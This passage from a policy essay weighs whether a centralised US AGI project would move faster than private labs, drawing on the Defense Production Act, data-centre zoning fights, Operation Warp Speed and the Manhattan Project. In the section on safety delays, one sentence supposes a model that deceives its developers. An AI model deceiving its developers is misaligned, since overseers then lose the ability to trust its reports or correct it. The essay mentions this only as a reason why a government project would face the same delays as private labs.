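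| End duplicated training | A new law merging the labs, or perhaps forced contracts under Title I | Courts have barely tested forced contracts |

The government regularly uses priority orders, which companies must fill before any others. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls this queue-jumping. A national project could use priority orders to get chips from Nvidia or transformers for its data centres ahead of other customers, but this would not increase the factories' output. American priority orders also have no legal force in Taiwan's chip factories, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that bringing foreign supply chains home would take years.

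The priority power excludes contracts of employment, as the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) sets out, so the government could not use it to assign researchers to a project. The government also could not take the labs' data centres under the Act. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the companies would therefore need a different legal basis.

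*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to centralise development by compelling companies to accept defence contracts. Rozenshtein describes this power as largely untested. Some agencies think it covers products that a company doesn't ordinarily make, but the law is unclear, and companies can refuse such orders under the default rules. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein expected that if Anthropic resisted a formal order, it would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order. A lab ordered to merge with its rivals could do the same, and the government might spend the first months of its project in court.

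Managers of a merged project could tell their staff to share their best training methods. Separate labs could also share some secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the Act lets the president set up voluntary agreements with industry, and that participating companies have a defence against antitrust claims. But the leading lab would have little reason to volunteer its best training methods.

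Congress could also take some of these powers away. It let most of the Act lapse in October and November 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts during that time, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. The priority system also involves paperwork. Under the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), companies that run nuclear weapons laboratories have to request a rating through a federal contracting officer.

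### Local votes and federal land

Private AI development was also meeting considerable resistance by late 2026. On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped data centres, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% voted to ban any data centre that needs more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis had already spent over $42 million on a 250-megawatt site there, with the city's approval, and sued nine days after the vote.

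These votes threaten future sites more than current ones. Prologis argues that Ohio law protects projects that already have permits. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre under the old zoning rules because its developers had applied before the city changed them. A company can also look for another town, although each refusal delays it.

A federal project could build on federal land, where a city's zoning rules do not bind the federal government. A US Geological Survey study found that an area of federal land nearly the size of Montana might be suitable for data centres, as reported in *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026). But building there still requires following federal procedures. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data centre on public land by amending an existing right-of-way. It skipped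 both a public comment period and a new environmental review, according to *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026), written for a conservation group. In October a federal appeals board overturned the approval, holding that the bureau had to carry out a separate environmental review (News From The States, 2026, *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back to square one*).

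That project was private, but the same environmental review law applies to what federal agencies build themselves. A lab that builds on private land can often avoid review, so a government project could bypass the voters of Trenton and still lose a year to a review that its private rivals never faced.

Congress could exempt the project from review and overrule local bans on private land. But its members answer to many of the same voters as local officials, and in November a dozen Democrats in Washington were already moving to ban data centres on public land or investigate the deals behind them. State legislatures are no more likely to intervene. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) points out that states have overruled cities to get housing built, but argues that they are unlikely to do so for something as unpopular as a data centre.

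### Power, money and safety delays

Electricity is harder to get than land. Dubach reports that the wait for large gas turbines has reached six years, and transformers and circuit breakers are also scarce. A government project could use priority orders to jump these queues, which would speed up the project but delay the buyers already waiting. Making more of the equipment takes money and time. In April 2026 President Trump invoked Title III of the Defense Production Act for grid equipment and other energy projects, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* found no clear source of funding for the work. ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* adds that the orders named no projects and set no timelines for awards.

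A government project would be better protected from falls in the stock market. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). If the fall lasts, labs will find it harder to raise money for chips, whereas a government can keep borrowing through a slump. But a government project would depend on Congress to approve its spending. In September 2026, Congress had not agreed a full budget, so it passed a stopgap that held agencies at the previous year's spending levels until 11 December. The stopgap also barred the Pentagon from starting new production programmes, according to Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. A state AI project that needed a new data centre that autumn might have had to wait.

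Two of the year's best-known delays came from inside the labs. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A government project would face the same problems, because a model that deceives its developers would still do so if they worked for the government. The project might well wait longer because it would have no domestic rival to overtake it, and Aschenbrenner would consider the longer wait an advantage. The intelligence agencies could perhaps shorten the security work, but they could also help Anthropic with that as a private company.

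### Using the same powers for separate labs

The government can use most of the powers in the table without centralising development. It can give priority ratings to orders from several companies, lease federal land to all of them and pay for transformer factories that serve the whole grid. A fair comparison is therefore between a national project and private labs that have the same help, and in that comparison the project loses much of its speed advantage.

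A single project would still have two advantages. It could put all the labs' chips into one training run or into many more experiments. The labs now use part of their computing power to repeat one another's work. It could also require researchers to share their methods fully, which voluntary agreements are unlikely to achieve. The case for speed depends heavily on how much these two advantages would accelerate progress.

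Supporters of a national project could answer that the government would never use its powers so freely for private firms. Congress might overrule a town for a defence laboratory but not for Amazon, and it might vote trillions for a public project but not for companies whose shareholders would keep the profits. This is plausible, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with 2020 relies on something like it. But the Trump administration has already tried to open federal land to a commercial data centre and invoked the Defense Production Act for the grid, while the labs were still separate. The first attempt failed for lack of an environmental review and the second still lacked money, and a national project would also need a review and funding.

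## The case that the form of the project decides its speed

How often a national project had to wait for Congress or for officials would depend on its design. The third position in the dispute is that these designs differ so much in speed that the label "government project" alone predicts very little about how fast a project would move.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* comes closest to this position. Davidson and Hadshar say it is unclear whether the gain from pooled computing power would outweigh the delays from bureaucracy and lost innovation, and they don't estimate the difference. The effect on the American lead is even harder to predict, because China might respond by centralising too, and might do it more efficiently.

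They also judge that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is much larger than the difference between having one project and several. They are judging overall merit, including the risk that a small group seizes power, and don't rank designs by speed. A good project by their standards would have thorough checks on its power, some of which would take time. Still, how well an arrangement is designed could also affect speed more than the number of projects does. In their bad version of several projects, poorly aimed regulation wastes the labs' time, and a well-run national project might easily outpace those labs.

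But Davidson and Hadshar add that a government that could run a fast national project could probably also write sensible rules for private labs, since both depend on the government doing its job well. Comparing the best single project with badly regulated labs therefore makes centralisation look faster than it is likely to be.

### Four designs

Chessen and Martell prefer an Apollo-style programme led by civilians. It would pay for power plants, safety research, a national store of training data and work on alternatives to the transformer, the type of model behind today's leading systems. Chessen and Martell say little about who would choose what to fund.

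Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, would also leave the labs in place. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), he proposes that the government set the goal of building an AI system that could do ten years of AI research in one, and define the tests for reaching it. The government would also coordinate computing power and security, and fund a few ambitious projects at start-ups and public laboratories. He cites a workshop of six forecasters and five policy experts, who doubted that the government could manage AI research directly when most of the talent works for a few private labs. Laye is certain that his plan would reach the goal within a year. He doesn't estimate how long the labs would take without it, so even if he is right, we can't tell how much time the plan would save.

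The philosopher William MacAskill goes much further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Under his proposal, nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would ban frontier training outside a joint project. The project would then hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models.

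In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has taken direct control of development and asks how it could reduce the dangers. She takes no position on whether it should centralise.

| Design | Who decides | Who does the research | Controls that would take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style programme | Federal coordinators, with their powers left open | Companies and other researchers with federal funding | Appropriations and the choice of what to fund |
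| "Operation Warp Speed for AI" | Government sets goals and tests, and companies run their own labs | Existing labs, start-ups and public laboratories | Security rules and agreed tests |
| International project | Member governments, with 52% of votes for the US | One or more companies under contract | Two-thirds votes on major decisions |
| US project with safety features | A board of technical experts, with power from Congress | The project's own teams, including contractors | A safety case and a board vote at each checkpoint |

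MacAskill's voting rules would delay research less than they might seem to, because the United States could settle most questions alone, presumably including when to start a training run. Releasing a model's weights, deploying it or choosing the values to train into it would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of six of the nine founders. A dispute over deployment would mainly delay customers' access to a finished model, though a dispute over values could delay the model's completion.

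Two of his safeguards against an American takeover of the project could slow the work more. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Researchers would get very little done if they needed that agreement every time they worked on a model, so the founders would presumably have to grant lasting permission.

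MacAskill accepts that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one and might innovate less than private labs. He still expects it to accelerate AI, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. That depends on starting soon. On current trends, he writes, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments would find it hard to agree to spend that much on one project, let alone $10 trillion. He wants the project to gain a lead so that it can slow down later, when AI is rapidly improving itself.

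Hastings-Woodhouse's project would stop more often. Its technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue, before pre-training a model, after pre-training it, and before anyone inside the project used it. They would need another before giving the model access to new systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each time. If each of the first three reviews delayed a model by three weeks, a model that would otherwise take six months would take about eight, although the teams could spend some of the wait working on its successor.

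A longer delay could come from the safety cases. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it, and she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Such a pause would have no fixed end. She sees the freedom to pause as an advantage over private labs, which might weaken their limits for fear of being overtaken.

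### Operation Warp Speed

Laye's model, Operation Warp Speed, is the best evidence that a well-designed government programme can be fast. It was a partnership between the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services to speed up vaccines, treatments and tests for Covid-19. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020, aiming to produce 300 million vaccine doses and have the first ready by January 2021. The Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

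The first authorisation came 30 weeks after the launch. The trade publication BioCentury recounts that when the programme began, critics pointed out that nobody had ever taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years. But the 30 weeks do not include the early work. Research began in January 2020, the first US trials had started by the end of March, and HHS gave money to three vaccine companies before the programme formally existed. The whole effort took about eleven months, still far less time than any earlier vaccine had taken.

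The programme was also expensive. *Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 Vaccine*, a Stanford teaching case by Thiagaraj and Schulman (2021), puts the programme's initial budget at nearly $10 billion and its total funding by late 2020 at $18 billion. By mid-March 2021 the two departments had committed at least $20 billion, according to *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

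Much of the time saved came from doing several steps at once. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes companies that began large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still running, and started large trials before finishing small ones. One company took three weeks to review its data between the second and third phases of testing, which it said would normally take six months. If a vaccine had failed, the doses already made would have been worthless. The government took on much of this risk by agreeing to pay Moderna and four other companies as they reached production milestones, even if their vaccines were never authorised.

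The programme also backed six vaccines based on three technologies, two of which had never produced a licensed vaccine. By late March 2021, three of the vaccines had authorisation. The other three companies had received initial production awards totalling $4.6 billion. Sanofi's award was $1.8 billion, 50% more than Moderna's. Sanofi was using the same technology as one of its existing flu vaccines, so a cautious official who could back only one company might well have chosen it. But early trial results set Sanofi back, and it was starting a new mid-stage trial in February 2021.

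Having several suppliers also made it easier to drop a bad one. Qian and Xu's theory, described earlier, is that a state screens research heavily at the start because nobody believes it will cut off money later. The vaccine contracts let the Defense Department drop a company whose vaccine failed, and it could then buy from the others. Between December 2020 and February 2021, after seeing trial results, it ordered another 200 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna. A centralised AI project could threaten to cut off one of several teams, but it could hardly threaten to cut off its only training effort.

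A small group made these choices, largely in private. Thiagaraj and Schulman report that the programme never published its criteria for choosing companies, which drew criticism in the Senate. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, held shares in Moderna and had sat on its board until his appointment. They also say that a more open process might not have picked a technology as risky as Moderna's. If they are right, some of the programme's speed came from having few reviewers, and Congress might not accept so few for long in a project as powerful as a national AI laboratory.

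### Contracts in 54 days

Much of the vaccine money went through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from the usual federal purchasing rules. The government and a company can write the terms from scratch, and the company doesn't have to adopt the government's accounting methods. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that six of the vaccine agreements took a median of 54 days from the request for proposals to the award, although one took about eight months.

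The exemption alone cannot explain this. In an earlier sample, 11 Defense Department agreements of the same type took a median of nearly ten months, compared with about nine for 129 ordinary contracts related to weapons systems. The samples are small or cover different goods, but they don't suggest that the flexible agreements were normally quicker.

Officials had taken several other shortcuts in 2020. They added vaccine work to existing agreements with some companies, and let Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca start before they had settled all the terms. The CARES Act, the relief law Congress passed in March 2020, let a less senior official approve the awards and let the department notify Congress afterwards. Moderna received $5.3 billion through ordinary procurement contracts and still finished second. Urgency and fewer approvals probably mattered more than the type of contract.

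America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) recommends that Congress let agencies across the whole government sign other transaction agreements, as part of a plan to speed up the government's use of AI. Going by GAO's figures, agencies might gain this power and still take ten months to sign an agreement.

Speed also depended on having enough experienced purchasing staff. The volume of contracts overwhelmed HHS's own, so HHS relied on the Army's. When HHS later took over the remaining vaccine work, it needed help from contractors and Defense Department staff and had no specific schedule for the work, according to Inside Government Contracts' *New GAO Report HHS Faces Outstanding Issues as It Assumes Vaccine Responsibilities* (2022). A new AI agency would start with no purchasing staff and would have to borrow some or spend its first months hiring.

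The shortcuts made the spending harder to follow. GAO found that three departments had failed to label at least $1.6 billion of these agreements as Covid spending. The federal database also showed $7.2 billion going to one management firm, but the firm had passed nearly all of it to five drug companies.

### Where the programme fell behind

Production was much slower than research. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls roughly ten times too high. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the programme's goal of 300 million.

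Manufacturers lacked factory space, materials and trained staff. One plant told GAO it had waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week. The government had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts by December 2020, and most companies found the ratings useful. But the ratings began to crowd out producers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. The Defense Department sent 16 people to check quality at two plants that could not hire enough staff.

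One of the worst failures happened at a plant that the government had prepared in advance. In 2012, HHS contracted Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. According to Thiagaraj and Schulman, the company failed to complete a required test, which was to produce 50 million flu vaccine doses by June 2020. That month, the government gave it $628 million to make Covid vaccines. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson announced that workers at the factory had contaminated 15 million doses of its vaccine.

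State and local health officials also told GAO that they often didn't know how many doses would arrive or when. But output rose from an average of eight million doses a week in the first two months to 24 million a week by March 2021.

An AI project short of supplies would fall behind in research as well as distribution, because researchers need chips and data centres before they can train a model. A vaccine company, by contrast, could finish its trials while its factories were still short of supplies. Slow vaccine distribution is therefore relevant to AI, even though the closest parallel to a new frontier model is the first authorised vaccine.

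### How much of the speed came from the government

Pfizer, the first company to win authorisation, had limited the US government's involvement. It turned down American research money to avoid getting caught in government bureaucracy, according to Thiagaraj and Schulman. It accepted an order for 100 million doses at $19.50 each, to be paid for on delivery and only after authorisation. Unlike the other five companies, it had no government observers in its factories.

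Moderna, which accepted federal money and involvement in its development work, won authorisation seven days after Pfizer. That gap is much too small to show that government involvement slowed Moderna. Pfizer also had some state help. Its German partner, BioNTech, received $445 million from the German government, and Pfizer had a guaranteed American buyer and priority access to supplies.

Federal money probably made more difference to Moderna. It had no approved product at the end of 2019, and in April 2020 HHS agreed to give it $430 million for trials and other development work. The leading AI labs are more like Pfizer, since they can raise large sums themselves, but a start-up with an untested alternative to the transformer would be closer to Moderna's position. This comparison supports Chessen and Martell's idea of funding research that companies neglect.

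Most of the basic science was already done when Operation Warp Speed began. Government scientists had studied the related SARS virus, and used that work to design a vaccine target within hours of learning the new virus's genetic sequence. Moderna had worked on its technology since 2010, and all six companies had earlier experience with the methods they used. The remaining work was mostly testing and manufacturing, where people knew the steps and could spend money to shorten them. Building data centres and scaling up known training methods are similar, but the programme gives little evidence about whether a government can speed up the search for new training methods, where the steps aren't known in advance.

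Some of the time saved also came from shortening a regulatory wait. A full vaccine licence usually requires at least six months of safety data after the last dose, but the first two emergency authorisations relied on a median of about two months. A government AI project would have no comparable wait to shorten unless Congress began to require permits for training.

### A partnership of separate companies

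Operation Warp Speed did not centralise vaccine development. Its chief operating officer, General Gustave Perna, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that it was "the greatest public-private partnership in modern times". Six companies or partnerships developed their own vaccines and made most of the decisions about expanding production themselves. Defense officials counted on competition between them to keep prices down. The programme therefore shows that a government can help separate companies move faster, but it offers little evidence about what would happen if the government merged them.

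The same is true of two of the four AI designs. Under Laye's plan or an Apollo-style programme, OpenAI and Anthropic could go on training rival models, so neither plan would be a centralised project. Both are better seen as alternatives to centralisation, so their likely speed is not a reason to merge the labs.

A centralised project could still copy some of the programme's methods. The most promising is paying for capacity before anyone knows exactly how much the project will need. MacAskill suggests that governments commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, so that Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could expand with less risk. But a government could make the same commitment on behalf of several private labs.

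A centralised project could also hire several companies, as MacAskill's design allows and as NASA has done with fixed-price contracts for spacecraft. If it paid three labs to train models independently, it would legally control all frontier training, but each lab would keep its own management and ideas, and the project could drop one that fell behind. However, it would have to divide its chips between the labs, so the more of them it funded in parallel, as Operation Warp Speed did with vaccine developers, the less computing power it could put into any one model.

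## Can a government suspend its own procedures? The Manhattan Project

Unlike Operation Warp Speed, which helped separate companies, the Manhattan Project brought nearly all American work on the atomic bomb under one command. The Army ran it without most of the rules that James Q. Wilson thought democratic politics would always impose on public agencies. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and his scientists exploded the first bomb 34 months later. Gibbons notes that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

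But the government had already been looking into the bomb for almost three years when Groves arrived, and it got very little done in the first two. Both sides of the argument about AI can therefore find support in the project's history.

### Two years to reach a decision

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other nuclei. German chemists discovered this splitting, called fission, in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, to warn him that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany was probably working on it. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), recounts that more than two months passed before Roosevelt saw the friend who was carrying the letter.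 Within ten days of that meeting, Roosevelt had appointed a Uranium Committee and it had met.

Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the committee. On 1 November 1939 it recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments, and it named a bomb as one possible result. The government never carried out some of the committee's other recommendations, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account from 1945. The first money, $6,000, came in February 1940. University scientists did most of the research that year, and private foundations paid for most of it.

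Procedure was only part of the trouble. Good physicists also doubted that a bomb was possible. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who was trying to start a chain reaction at Columbia University, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the lighter kind that splits easily, and nobody had separated enough of it to find out whether it would explode.

A reorganisation did not help much either. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, head of the Carnegie Institution, proposed a National Defense Research Committee to Roosevelt, who approved it in less than ten minutes. The new committee took over the uranium work, which no longer depended on the military for funds, but progress stayed slow for another year. The physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed for faster work, and an ally of his warned Bush that Briggs's committee was too slow and that the British were ahead, though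 they had fewer physicists. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Its members reported in May 1941 that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945, and in a second review in July, reviewers promised no immediate applications.

A British report then ended the delay. In July 1941 Bush received a draft from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists that the British government had set up the year before. The committee had calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. On 9 October Bush took these findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but to come back before building any factories. A third American review confirmed the main British conclusions in November. Bush did not wait for Roosevelt to return that review. The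 *Smyth Report* describes a meeting on 18 December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, at which Bush's deputy, James Conant, announced an all-out effort. Roosevelt returned the review in January 1942 with a handwritten OK and the advice that "you had best keep this in your own safe".

Roosevelt's instruction to hurry came 26 months after Einstein's letter. A national AI project would not have to wait for proof that the technology works, since the labs have already supplied it. But a similar delay could happen on a smaller scale whenever somebody inside the project proposed a method that the reviewers doubted. In 1941 an independent group in another country had the evidence that the American reviewers lacked. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, separate decision makers give an idea this kind of second chance. A country with one AI project would have to hope for such help from universities or from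 abroad.

### A summer of drift under wartime law

Congress and the president removed most of the purchasing rules within three weeks of Pearl Harbor. *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) let the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission sign contracts without regard to the usual contract law. These agencies did not have to advertise, take competing bids or ask for bonds. They could start work on a letter of intent, pay in advance and change the terms later.

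The government dropped the steps that took the most time but kept several rules, including some that protected against profiteering. The departments could spend only what Congress had appropriated, and they had to report their contracts to the president at least quarterly, listing secret ones separately. A contractor's fixed fee could not exceed 7% of the estimated cost. Fees that rose with actual spending remained illegal because they would have rewarded waste. Laws on wages and hours still applied.

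These freedoms alone did not make the bomb project fast. In the summer of 1942 the Army took over construction and gave it to Colonel James Marshall, a cautious engineer who knew no nuclear physics. He put off buying an excellent site in Tennessee until he had studied it further, while the scientists pressed him to buy it at once. The Army and the scientists' committee worked in parallel, and nobody had the job of settling their disagreements. The project also had trouble getting scarce materials.

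On 17 September the Army placed Groves above Marshall, with orders to "take complete charge of the entire project". Within two days he had moved to buy the Tennessee site. Groves had been running all the Army's construction inside the United States, including the Pentagon. At its peak that work employed a million men and cost $720 million a month, according to his biographer, Robert Norris. He knew the executives of the big engineering firms and the wartime boards that handed out materials.

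In September, unlike in August, one person had the authority to decide and was willing to use it, while the war, the president and the contract law stayed the same. Norris believes the project would have taken longer without Groves and might have failed. A biographer can't prove that, but the summer under Marshall is fairly good evidence for it.

The Army's first choice to lead the Manhattan Project was the wrong man for the job. It replaced him within months because Vannevar Bush was pushing for a change and officials feared that Germany was ahead. An AI project with one powerful director would depend just as heavily on that appointment, and a slow director would be harder to spot without a rival lab for comparison.

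### What Groves could do

Groves answered to very few people. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed an oversight committee of seven or nine, but Groves asked for three because he could keep three people well informed, according to the encyclopedia article *Military Policy Committee*. He got his way. His money came from larger Army appropriations, and only a handful of congressional leaders knew what it was for. Gosling writes that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, since he knew the money would keep coming as long as the White House supported him.

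He also had powers over land that no AI developer has today. About 3,000 people lived on the Tennessee site, and the government removed them within weeks. The farmers there had no vote on the matter, unlike the residents of Trenton, Ohio, who were able to vote to ban large data centres.

Materials were harder to get than money. The War Production Board, which controlled wartime industry, gave each programme a priority rating. Groves asked its chairman for the top rating, but the chairman refused. According to *Groves takes command*, an article on the history of Los Alamos, Groves then threatened to tell the president that the project would have to be cancelled because the board would not support it, and the chairman gave in. From 26 September the project could put the highest rating, AAA, on individual orders. In an interview kept by the Nuclear Museum (1965), Conant called this one of the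 project's turning points.

In the project's own record of its purchasing (Manhattan District, 1947), the victory looks less complete. Officials kept the general rating at AA-3, the same as other war construction, to avoid attracting attention, and raised it to AA-1 only in July 1944. Until then, staff had to justify urgent orders one at a time and obtain hundreds of special directives from the board. They won some exemptions, such as permission from June 1943 to buy machine tools without the board's prior approval. Even so, shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators were the most serious threat to the schedule of one of the main plants. When there wasn't enough copper for its magnets, the Treasury lent almost 15,000 tons of silver to use instead.

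Private firms and universities did most of the hiring and management. The chemical company DuPont ran plutonium production, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran the uranium plants, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. DuPont's managers were reluctant because they doubted that the process would work in time and because people had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War. Groves appealed to their patriotism, and DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar over its costs, gave the government all patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war.

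Bringing in a large company annoyed many of the scientists. At the University of Chicago they complained that their laboratory was turning into a subsidiary of DuPont. Groves recalled that some of them had offered to design and build the plutonium plant themselves if he gave them 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. DuPont's construction force for the plant later reached 45,000. The scientists had badly underestimated the job, and an organisation used to building big factories was better at it than they would have been.

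A contractor-run AI project could borrow this arrangement. But today's leading labs already do their own research and have their data centres built, so the government would have less to organise than Groves did. The labs would also give up far more than DuPont, which kept its ordinary business throughout the war, because OpenAI or Anthropic would be handing over its main product.

### Five reviews in 46 days

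The choice of how to make the bomb's fuel shows how the project took a decision. There were four serious candidates in 1942. Three of them separated uranium-235 from the heavier and far more common uranium-238:

- the centrifuge, which spun uranium gas so that the lighter atoms collected near the centre
- gaseous diffusion, which pushed the gas through barriers with millions of tiny holes, which lighter molecules pass a little more readily
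- the electromagnetic method, which bent a beam of uranium atoms with magnets, so that the lighter ones curved more sharply

The remaining candidate was a reactor, then called a pile, that would turn uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that also splits easily.

| Date in 1942 | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May | Heads of the research programmes | Push all four methods as fast as possible |
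| 12 November | Military Policy Committee | Drop the centrifuge and build the other three at full scale, without pilot plants |
| 14 November | Scientists' executive committee | Agree, with gaseous diffusion behind the other two |
| 18 November to early December | Review committee under Warren Lewis of MIT | Put gaseous diffusion first and build only a small electromagnetic plant |
| 9 and 10 December | Scientists' committee, then Conant and the Lewis committee | Compromise on the electromagnetic plant |
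| 28 December | President Roosevelt | Approve the programme, with about $500 million itemised |

In May the scientists could not tell which method was best, and they had plenty of money, so they kept all four. In September Groves announced that he wanted the field narrowed by the end of the year. Teams at Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago and the University of Virginia knew that the November meetings would decide their future and competed hard. The centrifuge lost because its parts kept failing from vibration.

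The plan went through five rounds of review between 12 November and 28 December. Critics of a government AI project fear this sort of chain of approvals, but this one took 46 days. Most of the reviewers already knew the work, and Lewis's group toured the laboratories in about two weeks. The project also went ahead before final approval. Contractors were preparing the Tennessee site in the autumn. Groves told DuPont to start designing and building on 1 December, a day before Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in Chicago and almost four weeks before Roosevelt approved the plan.

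The safety review of Fermi's reactor was just as short. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had decided to build it under a university sports ground without telling Groves or the scientists' committee. When they found out, Groves and several scientists correctly concluded within a few days that it posed little danger to the city. A modern agency would be very unlikely to approve the first reactor in history, in the middle of Chicago, within a week.

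Pursuing several methods mattered a great deal because the experts had ranked them badly. The British report had recommended gaseous diffusion alone and dismissed the others, including plutonium. Lewis's committee also ranked gaseous diffusion first. But for most of 1943 and 1944 nobody could make a working barrier, and by the summer of 1944 even the British had given up on the method. The electromagnetic plant, which Lewis's committee had thought too weak to matter, did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Plutonium fuelled the July 1945 test. A project that had pursued only gaseous diffusion would probably have finished later.

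Barak (2023), in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, argues that most of the Manhattan Project's huge cost came from its compressed schedule. When its leaders had three approaches to choose from, they tended to pay for all three, and they spent more money whenever it would save time. Economists later worked out when parallel development of this kind is worth the cost.

Skipping the pilot plants saved less time than Groves had hoped. In January 1943 he demanded that the first unit of the electromagnetic plant be running by 1 July. It started up in the autumn, but tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves shut the unit down on 15 December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would have revealed many of these faults earlier,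 but skipping it may still have saved time, because building and testing one would also have taken months.

### The method that the project missed

One useful method survived only because the Navy funded it outside the project. The physicist Philip Abelson had found that uranium could be partly separated between a hot wall and a cold one, a process called liquid thermal diffusion. The Uranium Committee considered it in 1940 and decided it wasn't worth pursuing. Abelson moved to the Naval Research Laboratory, which gave him more support. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, so Abelson carried on separately and began building a plant at the Philadelphia Naval Yard in January 1944.

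In April 1944, with the electromagnetic and gaseous diffusion plants both in trouble, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, wrote to Groves about Abelson's work, which Groves had not kept up with. Groves sent a team to Philadelphia, saw that slightly enriched uranium would make a better starting material for the electromagnetic plant, and gave a contractor 90 days to build a version with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's.

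A strict merger of all American uranium research would probably have ended Abelson's work in 1940 or 1942. The Navy kept it going because it wanted submarine reactors and had its own budget. This is a stronger argument against closing all but one AI lab than anything in Groves's relations with Congress. The case also shows what a powerful central director can do with an outsider's idea, since Groves went from a letter to a construction order in about five months.

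### The price of secrecy

Secrecy removed much of the political interference, but it burdened the scientists. The project told people only what they needed to know for their own task, a practice called compartmentalisation. Many workers first learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

Szilard blamed this practice for part of the delay before 1942. He and Fermi were studying fission at Columbia, while Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium there. Szilard wrote that restrictions imposed in 1940 left the two groups with too little contact. He and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements but failed to see that separated uranium could make a small, light bomb. A few British physicists, who were free to discuss both subjects with one another, did see it. Szilard thought the American government might never have learned of the possibility if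 the British had not told it.

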